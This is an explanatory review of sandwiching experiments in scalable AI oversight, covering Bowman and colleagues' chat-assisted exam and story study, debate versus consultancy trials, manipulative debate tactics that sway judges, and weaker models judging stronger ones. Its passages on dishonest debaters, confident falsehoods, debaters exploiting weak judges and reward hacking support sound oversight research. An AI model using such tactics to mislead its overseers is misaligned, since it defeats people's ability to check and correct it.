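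A commenter under Cotra's post raised this problem for moral questions. In the commenter's example, the crowd workers who train a model mostly oppose abortion, while the experts mostly support abortion rights. A successful technique would have to learn from the workers yet produce answers they reject. The commenter then imagined applying the same technique to the experts and getting a model that favours legalising infanticide, and asked whether the experts could object or would have to accept this as better performance. A model can do well on medical questions by telling people what experts already know, but experts disagree with each other on moral questions, and people also have preferences about which of their own preferences should win when these conflict. The commenter concluded that sandwiching was the wrong test for moral questions, because people can disagree about them without anyone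 being mistaken.

Cotra thought the important distinction was whether the people evaluating an answer could tell what was going on, not whether the question was a moral one. She expected hard moral and medical questions to call for similar techniques, though she wasn't sure sandwiching would work out.

Wentworth replied that such disagreements are a small part of human values. Most values are so obvious that nobody thinks of them as moral questions until someone points them out. For example, people who ask for a fusion power plant probably also want one that can't easily be turned into a bomb, even if they never say so. An AI system that is stuck on the ethics of abortion has already absorbed most of what matters, and is unlikely to flood a room to fill a cauldron. Wentworth thought that aligning an AI system with one person picked at random would probably turn out reasonably well, and would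 avoid nearly all of the risk of human extinction. The commenter objected that training a language model to discuss morality well would not get anyone most of the way to safety. Wentworth agreed, but did not see how this was relevant to the argument.

A sandwiching experiment on abortion wouldn't work, because it needs a standard that the non-experts would accept, and there isn't one. Wentworth may well be right about which values matter most for safety, but that doesn't provide such a standard. It is better to choose tasks on which the experts and non-experts share a goal, and to check that they do. To check, researchers could wait until after the scoring and then show the non-experts the experts' reasons for each disputed verdict. If the non-experts change their minds, they were probably missing knowledge. If they understand the reasons and still disagree, the dispute may be about values.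 The check is imperfect, since a good explanation can also persuade people of something false.

Researchers can also make the non-expert's own wishes the standard, as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* does. When questioned, users can answer that they don't care or that they don't know, which distinguishes a lack of preference from a lack of understanding. However, the simulated users in the main experiment had the complete list of intended requirements. Real users may form a preference only when asked, which would change the standard during the experiment.

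## The first experiment, on exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, published the first sandwiching experiment on 4 November 2022. They wanted to know whether the design could work with the models of the time. This required tasks that careful people do badly alone but much better with a model's help, because otherwise no oversight technique that relies on such help could work. They tried open chat, in which participants could ask the model whatever they liked. They saw it as an obvious starting point and did not expect it to prove the best approach.

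### Two relaxations

In Cotra's examples, non-experts train the model and experts judge the result. Bowman and colleagues relaxed both parts.

The participants could only talk to the model, not train it or look inside it, and their goal was to get the best answers they could from the conversation. This rules out many techniques, but Bowman and colleagues argue that a success would be nearly as informative as one in the full design. If people can reliably get good answers by chatting, developers could probably use those answers to train the model afterwards, given enough conversations and a large enough model. The experiment did not include this training, and the answers would need to be reliable, since a model trained on them could also learn the participants' mistakes.

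The other relaxation removed the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions that already had known answers, and their score was the percentage they got right. This made scoring easy and immediate, but without experts, nobody could measure how well the same model would have done under their supervision.

### Questions, participants and model

The exam questions came from MMLU, a test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students had collected nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, such as practice material for medical licensing exams. One question in the experiment was about the legal name for a clause in a deed that limits later owners to single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The answer is a negative covenant, which few people without legal training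 would know.

The stories came from *QuALITY*, a reading test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Most are older science fiction, with some magazine articles, and they average about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. Reading one properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes to answer a question about it. Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus for questions that people answered correctly after reading the whole text but mostly got wrong after seeing it for less than a minute. About half of the final questions are hard in this sense, so a quick keyword search is often not enough.

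Participants were non-experts on the exam questions because they lacked knowledge, and on the short stories only because they lacked time. Anyone who reads English well could have answered most of the story questions if given an afternoon.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each task. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without the model or any other outside resource.

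The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Participants saw a chat window next to the question and its four options. On the exam questions, the chat started empty, and the model received only what the participant typed. On the stories, the model received the full text at the start, and the interface submitted whatever answer the participant had selected when the five minutes ran out. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation but left the conversation on the participant's screen. Resetting was useful because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers, so an early mistake tended to affect later ones.

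After each question, participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to certain, and then saw the correct answer.

### Results

Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone in up to three ways. In the simplest, they gave it the question and took the option it rated most probable. For the exam questions, they also tried putting five solved examples in the prompt. In the most elaborate method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model answered using that reasoning. For the exam questions, this method also included the five solved examples.

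They reported each human result both as an individual average and as a pooled vote of four people. To pool the votes, they treated each participant's confidence as the probability of the chosen option and divided the remainder equally among the other three options. They then multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. Under this rule, someone who is guessing, at 25%, has no influence, while someone who is nearly certain has a lot. For example, if two people choose A at 60%, one chooses B at 99% and the fourth is guessing, B wins by a factor of about 15.

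All figures in the table are percentages except calibration error, which measures how far people's confidence is from their accuracy, in percentage points. For each confidence level, Bowman and colleagues took the difference between that level and the share of correct answers, then averaged the differences. For example, if participants were right on 39% of the answers they gave with 42% confidence, the difference for that level would be 3 points.

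| | Exam accuracy | Exam calibration error | Exam average confidence | Story accuracy | Story calibration error | Story average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people, individually | 57.2 | 6 | 54 | 48.6 | 17 | 38 |
| Unaided people, pooled | 66.0 | 10 | – | 50.0 | 15 | – |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2 | 6 | – | 59.2 | 7 | – |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
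| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 16 | – | 66.9 | 17 | – |
| People with model, individually | 75.4 | 12 | 80 | 76.8 | 7 | 75 |
| People with model, pooled | 78.0 | 18 | – | 86.0 | 11 | – |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | – | 93.5 | – | – |

With the model's help, individuals scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result on both tasks, closing about 40% of the gap between the model and the published expert figures. They scored 18 points higher on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the stories than they did unaided. The often-quoted improvement of "up to 36 points" is the pooled result on the stories. Every participant in the results scored at least 71% with the model's help.

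The model affected participants' confidence differently on the two tasks. On the stories, unaided participants were underconfident, with an average confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 49%, and the model's help nearly closed this gap. On the exam questions, its help took them from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident, and their calibration error doubled. The tasks probably differed because participants could check the model's claims about a story against the text, but could check its claims about an exam question only against their own knowledge and more answers from the same model.

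### How participants questioned the model

Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets on the exam questions, but only 6.3 turns and hardly any resets on the stories, probably because of the time limit.

On the exam questions, participants had learned to trust the model's facts more than its reasoning, and they found it helpful to ask for definitions and background facts before showing it the question. One said this helped them avoid "getting primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues connect this with earlier research on people making decisions with AI help, which found that teams did worse if the system gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

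The negative covenant question illustrates the method. The participant first described the deed to the model without the answer options, and the model called the clause a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the options. After resetting the chat, the participant asked in turn what a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment were, and then which of these the clause resembled. The model chose the negative covenant. The participant then asked about easements, the remaining option, reset the chat again and asked the full question with all four options. The model again chose the negative covenant, which was correct.

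Another method was to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each one, and look for inconsistencies. Participants also found it useful to make the model show its steps and to combine several methods on one question. When they pointed out an error, the model usually corrected its assumptions, but it sometimes agreed just as readily when the participant had misunderstood.

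On the stories, participants used the model to find relevant passages. One participant's most reliable way to check the model's claims was to ask a question and then request a quotation containing the answer. Even a paraphrase often included a term they could search for, such as "radium gun" or "Jupiter". Some participants put facts they had already confirmed into their questions, for example asking why a character was absent from a party instead of whether he was there. The model was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints.

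Participants also had to notice when an answer made no sense. One question was about a space patrol captain who spends a night in a pleasure palace. A participant asked the model whether the captain ever gets mugged, and it answered yes, then described him taking revenge on a pirate in a space battle. The participant checked the other parts of the answer options one by one and still chose correctly.

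These methods work best when the model is inconsistent or the participant can check its answers against something else. In one published conversation, a participant was asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. In three separate chats, the participant asked about the experiment in general, then whether the answer was the laissez-faire style, then whether it was the authoritarian style. The model rejected both and twice favoured a democratic or participative style, giving plausible reasons about motivation and autonomy. The participant chose the democratic style, but the answer key lists the authoritarian style. Starting a new chat couldn't expose the mistake because the model made it consistently.

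### The order of abilities

On the short stories, the model did better than the non-experts and worse than the experts, as sandwiching requires. Unaided participants scored about 49% individually and 50% when pooled, the model scored between 59% and 67%, and readers with enough time scored 93.5%.

The exam questions are a doubtful case of sandwiching, because the model was not clearly better at them than the unaided participants. Unaided individuals and the model with a simple prompt both scored 57.2%. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the answers of four unaided participants, the score rose to 66.0%, about the same as the model's best result of 65.6%. That result relied on five correct answers in the prompt, so without outside help the model was probably a little worse than the four people together. The model may still have known many things the participants didn't, as their improvement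 with its help suggests.

Excluding one high scorer from each task makes this look worse. These participants scored 84% and 89% unaided. Bowman and colleagues attributed the scores to unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Adding them back would raise the average unaided score to about 63% on the exam questions, above the simply prompted model, and to about 57% on the stories, still slightly below it. The exclusions are reasonable, but the published results don't show how the model's help affected these two, and bad advice can do the most harm to people who already know the answer.

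The remaining exam participants, who came from Surge, were also quite knowledgeable, scoring 57.2% on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given MMLU questions to unspecialised workers on Mechanical Turk, although Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to test human participants on them. Those workers scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the Surge data and suggested that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

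### Stored answers and absent experts

No expert took part in the experiment, so the figures for experts come from elsewhere, and neither is quite what its label suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8% on the exam questions. They used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where they could find one, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, and made an "educated guess" where they couldn't. The figure is a sensible estimate of what specialists could score if each answered questions in their own subject, but nobody has taken the whole test and got that score.

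The figure for the stories was actually measured, but on ordinary readers. Pang and colleagues asked three crowd workers to answer each of 367 questions with no time limit and took the majority answer, which matched the stored answer 93.5% of the time. The stored answers also came from a majority vote, among other readers and the question's writer, so the figure measures how well one group of unhurried readers agrees with another. Because it is a pooled score, the fairer comparison is with the human-model teams' pooled score of 86.0% rather than 76.8%.

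*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all the MMLU exam questions are faulty, based on 5,700 questions checked by 14 experts. Some have the wrong stored answer, while others have several correct options, no correct option or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty. If the samples of 100 questions were typical, each contained six or seven faulty ones, and a team that was always right might have scored only about 95%. This affects the comparison with experts more than the comparison between people with and without the model, since both of those groups faced the same kinds of faults.

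### What the participants were told

The participants had two kinds of help from the researchers.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question so that they could find out which of their methods worked. This seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Only five of the eight participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was 0.7 points. The questions covered such varied subjects that seeing one answer rarely helped with the next. However, a participant who learned in the first ten questions not to trust the model's arithmetic would have benefited for most of both halves, and comparing the halves would largely miss this.

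The instructions were probably more important. Participants read that the assistant would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it, and that the researchers hoped they could reach 80% or 90%. They also read suggestions, such as asking for quotations and for the best arguments for and against each option, making the model criticise its own answers, and resetting it often. Some of this advice came from earlier participants. So they started with a fair idea of how far to trust the model. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to work out its reliability alone, and might get it badly wrong.

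Participants answered all their assisted questions first, so any practice effect would have raised their unaided scores and made the model seem less helpful. Boredom could have lowered those scores, since participants weren't paid for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues say they made a serious effort throughout.

### What the results support

With only 100 questions in each condition, chance could account for some of the differences. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the pooled gain from the model's help on the stories is 36 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12. On the exam questions, the pooled gain is 12 points with about the same margin, so the true gain could be close to zero. The average gain for individuals on the exam questions is more certain, at 18 points with a margin of at most 13. The 10-point lead of assisted individuals over the best model result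 has a margin of at most 9 points on either task. These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Four people per task are too few to estimate reliably how much participants differ.

It therefore seems safe to conclude that people chatting with this model could do better than either the people or the model alone, which is most of what Bowman and colleagues set out to show. The evidence is best for the stories, where the model clearly fell between the non-experts and the experts and the improvement was large. Bowman and colleagues also suggest that the model had abilities it didn't show when simply asked. This is plausible but less certain, because they never trained the model on expert answers to check.

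The experiment gave much weaker evidence that non-experts can tell when they are right. When the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was correct 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. It reached that confidence on 84 of the exam questions, and these included about 16 of the 22 wrong answers. On the stories, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers came with maximum confidence. Discarding every answer below maximum confidence would have removed only a few of the mistakes.

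The pooling rule is partly at fault. Multiplying probabilities makes sense if people have independent evidence, in which case four people who each choose the same option at 80% are almost certainly right. But these four had all consulted the same model. If it gave each of them the same plausible falsehood, their agreement would add very little evidence, yet the rule would still produce near-certainty. The same problem would affect any plan to make oversight safer by adding more supervisors who rely on the same assistant.

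Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using open chat to oversee more capable models. Four of their six reasons concern the experiment: the two relaxations, the answers shown after each question, the two dropped high scorers, and the model's earlier exposure to multiple-choice questions. Another is that chat draws out only the answers the model gives when asked, which may not reflect all its knowledge. The remaining reason is that participants sometimes believed confident falsehoods, which makes the method too unreliable for high-stakes use. This reason seems the most serious because better experimental design would not remove it.

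Researchers could not repeat the exam half of the experiment today with a leading model and the same questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the top 15 models all scored above 87% in early 2026 on a harder version of the test with ten options per question. The time limit on the stories is easier to adapt because it lets researchers decide how much the participants see.

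## Variants that withhold information from the overseer

Bowman and colleagues' experiment made ordinary readers non-experts by giving them only five minutes, too little time to read a whole story. Most later experiments of this kind withheld the story entirely.

Withholding text makes experiments much easier to run. Researchers can adjust the size of the information gap and use ordinary participants, and they don't need lawyers or doctors to check the results. If the text is fiction, overseers are also very unlikely to know the answer beforehand.

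### Missing text and missing concepts

An information gap is easier to close than a gap in expertise, because an overseer who sees enough quotations from a story eventually becomes an expert on it. For example, if the question is who hid a key, and the story contains the sentence "The captain slid the key under his bunk," someone who has read only that sentence understands it as well as someone who has read the whole story.

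Suppose the question is about a mathematical proof, and the decisive line is that a certain map is null-homotopic. An overseer who has never studied topology can confirm that the line appears in the proof, but this doesn't help much. The model has to explain the line, and the overseer can't check the explanation by looking at the page.

Experiments with hidden text therefore test whether people can reach the truth when someone else selects the facts, but not whether they can judge an argument they only partly understand. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the gap should ideally come from differences in several abilities, such as reasoning and factual knowledge, not only from access to information.

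### How debate and consultancy work

Most of these experiments test debate, with two debaters who know the text and a judge who hasn't read it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI through debate in 2018. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty is the best way to win, and a model trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers to the consultant scores 50%. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which raters can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

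Consultancy is harsher than the open chat Bowman and colleagues tested, where the assistant gave whatever answer it favoured. Kenton and colleagues call letting the model choose its answer open consultancy, and think that assigning the answer probably makes for a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar point about consultants that have to defend an answer they wouldn't endorse. If debate does better than consultancy, this suggests that an opponent helps when the adviser may be lying, but debate might still be no better than asking ordinary questions of a mostly honest model.

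### Early experiments with a time limit

The first experiments of this kind let judges see the story but limited their time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds per question. The workers sometimes saw only the story, sometimes also short extracts that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, and sometimes the writers' arguments as well. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

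Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Under the milder of two penalties for wrong answers, judges were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% with both rounds of arguments. The difference was not significant.

Judges who can skim the story don't have to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned about as much from skimming as from the arguments. They also point out that these debaters never had to answer a judge's questions or keep defending themselves until the judge was convinced.

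### Human debaters and a hidden story

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges and used people as debaters, in place of a more capable future model. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument. The questions came from the same reading test Bowman and colleagues used, and each had two answer options.

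The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, and then the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story, so the judge knew they were genuine, though they could still be misleading out of context. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so each round revealed at most about 1.8% of the text.

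On every turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability of the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For example, a judge who continues twice and finishes at 80% for the correct answer scores log₂(0.8) − 0.1 = −0.42. If the other answer is correct, p is 0.2 and the score is −2.42. A judge who says 50% immediately and stops scores −1.

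This rule rewards honest probabilities. Before the length penalty, a judge who is 80% sure can expect to score −0.72 by reporting 80% and −0.92 by reporting 95%. The length penalty discourages judges from continuing for so long that they see most of the story.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that someone with the full story would answer about 92.5% of questions correctly, because some questions are ambiguous or faulty. Debates were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%).

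The scores are less encouraging, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored higher on average by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Even without the length penalty, their average would have been slightly below −1, because they were too often confident and wrong. Debate reduced this overconfidence, but judges who were at least 95% confident were still right only 88% of the time.

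The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting data in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed over those months. The p-value was also close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the exact size of the advantage is doubtful.

### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues also examined the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition. They could assign several causes to each one.

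In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A more skilful liar would probably make this worse. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues think that more training for judges and better debaters would prevent many of these mistakes. This is plausible for the judges who stopped early, since a rule could require another round, but less clear for the debaters, because the dishonest ones would improve too.

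### People in place of the model

Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4 as debater and consultant, still with human judges. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also thought it responded less well to its opponent's arguments.

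Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when human consultants did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. They often caught it in an obvious lie, but they never quite lost their doubts when it was honest.

The main advantage of using skilled human debaters is that they could deceive competently before models could. Withstanding GPT-4's lies in 2023 was not much of a test for an oversight technique. Researchers could also ask the debaters afterwards what they had been trying to do.

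But it has the same drawbacks as Irving and Askell's design, which also had people in every role and so had no model between the non-experts and the experts. Human debaters also share the judge's concepts and ways of arguing, which a model might not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave people, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. If so, experiments with human debaters may overstate the advantage that honesty will have in debates between models.

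Michael and colleagues see a trend in their results, with debate becoming more accurate and consultancy less accurate as the debaters and consultants become more skilled. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing people with only one model, GPT-4, and the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from the human ones in either debate or consultancy.

### Language models take over the debate

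*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories and verified quotations but used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words.

They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a training period, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. Michael and colleagues had found the same ten-point advantage for debate with human debaters, and it now appeared with a model. It is hard to say why the advantage had not appeared earlier with GPT-4, because several things had changed at once, including the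 model, the selection of arguments and the training of the judges.

Some judges could question the debaters, while others only read a finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate, which surprised Khan and colleagues because questions should let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The result is convenient for researchers because many people can judge the same transcript. When judges made mistakes, the most common reason was again that the honest side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

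These results don't meet Bowman and colleagues' standard that the team should beat the model alone. When Khan and colleagues gave a language-model judge the full text, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so human judges would have done slightly better by accepting that model's answers than by judging a debate. Debate is useful here only if the judge can't trust the model to answer honestly, which is the situation the experiment was meant to simulate.

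Khan and colleagues also warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. Stronger models may know many things that no quotation can prove. Michael and colleagues had a similar worry about knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, such as an expert's intuition. A doctor may recognise a disease from thousands of earlier patients without being able to cite a passage that proves the diagnosis.

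### From missing text to missing knowledge

Two later studies came closer to testing a gap in expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims and had relevant scientific sources to cite.

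*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and there was no hidden text. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

In the table, the figures in brackets are the judges' accuracy before they had any help. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

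| Study | Debaters | What judges lacked | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The story | 88 | 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Knowledge of the research | 70.1 (63.2) | 60.0 (61.4) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Knowledge of the subject | 57.6 (41.3) | 48.8 (51.3) |

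The advantage over consultancy is similar in four of the five rows, but accuracy is much lower when judges lack knowledge. The studies differ in many other ways, including how much training the judges had, so the type of gap may not be the whole explanation.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct beliefs. Participants with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Their final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate. For sceptical participants, the advantage was under 5 points and not statistically significant. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 participants, so they provide less independent evidence than sessions with 896 different people would.

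The result from Carro and colleagues should be read more cautiously. Debate improved on the judges' initial answers by 16 points, a significant gain, while consultancy did not help. But the judges in the debate group happened to start well below chance. On final answers alone, debate leads by about 9 points. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, which gives that lead a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves from published sources, without having experts check them, so the ground truth is harder to establish than it would have been with a hidden story.

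Judges' confidence was also less informative in Carro and colleagues' study. Judgments with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' debates without questions. One would expect this if judges can check a quotation but have to take a scientific explanation partly on trust.

### Debates that exploit the judge

Hiding the text doesn't guarantee high accuracy either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the story's facts, but in most debates the researchers made one side use longer arguments, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts it had introduced early on.

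These changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the manipulation, and those who did were less likely to choose it. Such tricks probably work less often than they did in this experiment, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one language model. They didn't include consultancy, so the same tricks might shift verdicts even more without an opponent.

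Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The culprits whose accusers spoke first may have been easier to identify.

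## Variants that replace the people with models

Experiments with human participants are slow. Samuel Bowman, the first author of the 2022 experiment on exam questions and stories, estimated that setting one up usually takes several weeks. Researchers often need several attempts to work out a way for people to use the model, and each question then takes a participant at least tens of minutes. While Bowman was visiting Anthropic, people repeatedly asked him whether a weaker language model could do the non-expert's part.

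In 2022 Bowman described a variant called artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model takes the human's role. Once a setup works, researchers can test a new oversight technique in a few hours. They can also choose from a somewhat wider range of tasks, because a task only has to be too hard for the weaker model, not for people. But the weaker model must be good enough to make a real attempt at the human's role.

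He gave two examples. In one, a small chat model judges a debate between two more capable models about an exam question, with one debater arguing for a wrong answer. Better forms of debate should lead to more correct verdicts. In the other, a model that can take in only a little text at a time tries to answer a question about a long document by questioning a model that can take in much more. The questioning model is told that the other is not always consistent or trustworthy and needs extensive cross-examination.

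Bowman still prioritised experiments with people. Artificial sandwiching gives researchers no practice in organising human participants, or in dealing with the particular ways a model's behaviour can differ from what people want.

### Adding the misalignment by hand

A more basic problem with artificial sandwiching is that it doesn't test oversight if the two models differ only in ability. Suppose a small model answers 50% of exam questions correctly and a larger one answers 80%. The small model should accept every answer from the larger one, which gives the pair a score of 80%, so it has no reason to check anything.

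Researchers therefore have to add some misalignment themselves. Debate does this by assigning one side the wrong answer, but Bowman pointed out that this can only test techniques in which models argue against each other. In his second example, researchers try to do it by warning the weaker model, an approach he thought was likely to be brittle.

One commenter suggested chess, where researchers could control the misalignment. A strong chess model would set the expert standard. The non-expert would be a model of the same size trained on fewer games or for less time, and the assistant would be a copy of the strong model with a fault added. The weaker model would play against a copy of itself, get a move from the assistant every few turns, and then train on the games. If it reached the strong model's level, it would have learned from an unreliable assistant.

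The simplest fault would be for the assistant to recommend a random move with probability p, which makes it as good as the expert at p = 0 and useless at p = 1. The commenter preferred a subtler fault, in which some recommendations come from a model trained to lose with moves that look harmless to a weak player. Bowman replied that he wasn't sure whether learning from a noisy signal was a hard problem specific to alignment. His doubt seems fair for the random moves, which a model can average out over many games. It applies less to the moves designed to lose, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent error.

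Another commenter thought debate left out the interesting part of sandwiching, which was conveying information about a person's goal to a model that may be more competent than the person. A multiple-choice question avoids much of this problem because everyone knows the goal is to pick the right option. The commenter suggested giving the small model a hidden goal and having it work with the large model until the large model met that goal. A 2026 experiment on website design took almost this form.

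### Weaker models as judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a large version of Bowman's debate example in 2024. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the nine tasks included exam questions, mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Stored answers replaced the experts, so the experiment had no human participants.

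Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate's advantage over the judge answering alone was less consistent. When the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text questions with no hidden source, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference and Gemma 7B did worse.

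Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. On the text questions with no hidden source, this answer was correct 84% of the time. With a single adviser, judges were about as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones, which is close to the deference Bowman had predicted. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

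It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models' training prepares them better for answering questions than for judging debates. Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after a debate, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgments in this way. So a technique that fails with a weak model as judge might still work with a person.

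Kenton and colleagues only prompted their debaters, and described training them on the judge's verdicts as the obvious next step. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters this way with a weaker judge that stayed fixed. Compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but debaters learned to exploit the judge. Using a model as the judge is practical because training requires far more verdicts than people could easily supply.

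### Training on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger one trains on the labels, without conversation between them. Burns and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and noted that it resembles sandwiching.

The small model learns from correct answers before it labels new examples. Burns and colleagues call the share of the accuracy gap that the large model closes the performance gap recovered:

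PGR = (accuracy of large model trained on weak labels − accuracy of small model) / (accuracy of large model trained on correct answers − accuracy of small model).

A model can have a lower PGR than another model but a higher score. In one image-recognition test, AlexNet scored 56.6%. A newer model scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so it recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. A more capable model scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was only about 42% because it could have reached 74.9% with correct ones.

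Stored answers replace the experts. They also set a different upper limit from the one in sandwiching, because the denominator of performance gap recovered (PGR) uses the large model's latent ability instead of the accuracy of experts (E). A PGR of 100% would mean that weak labels had brought out everything the large model could do, even if experts could do much better.

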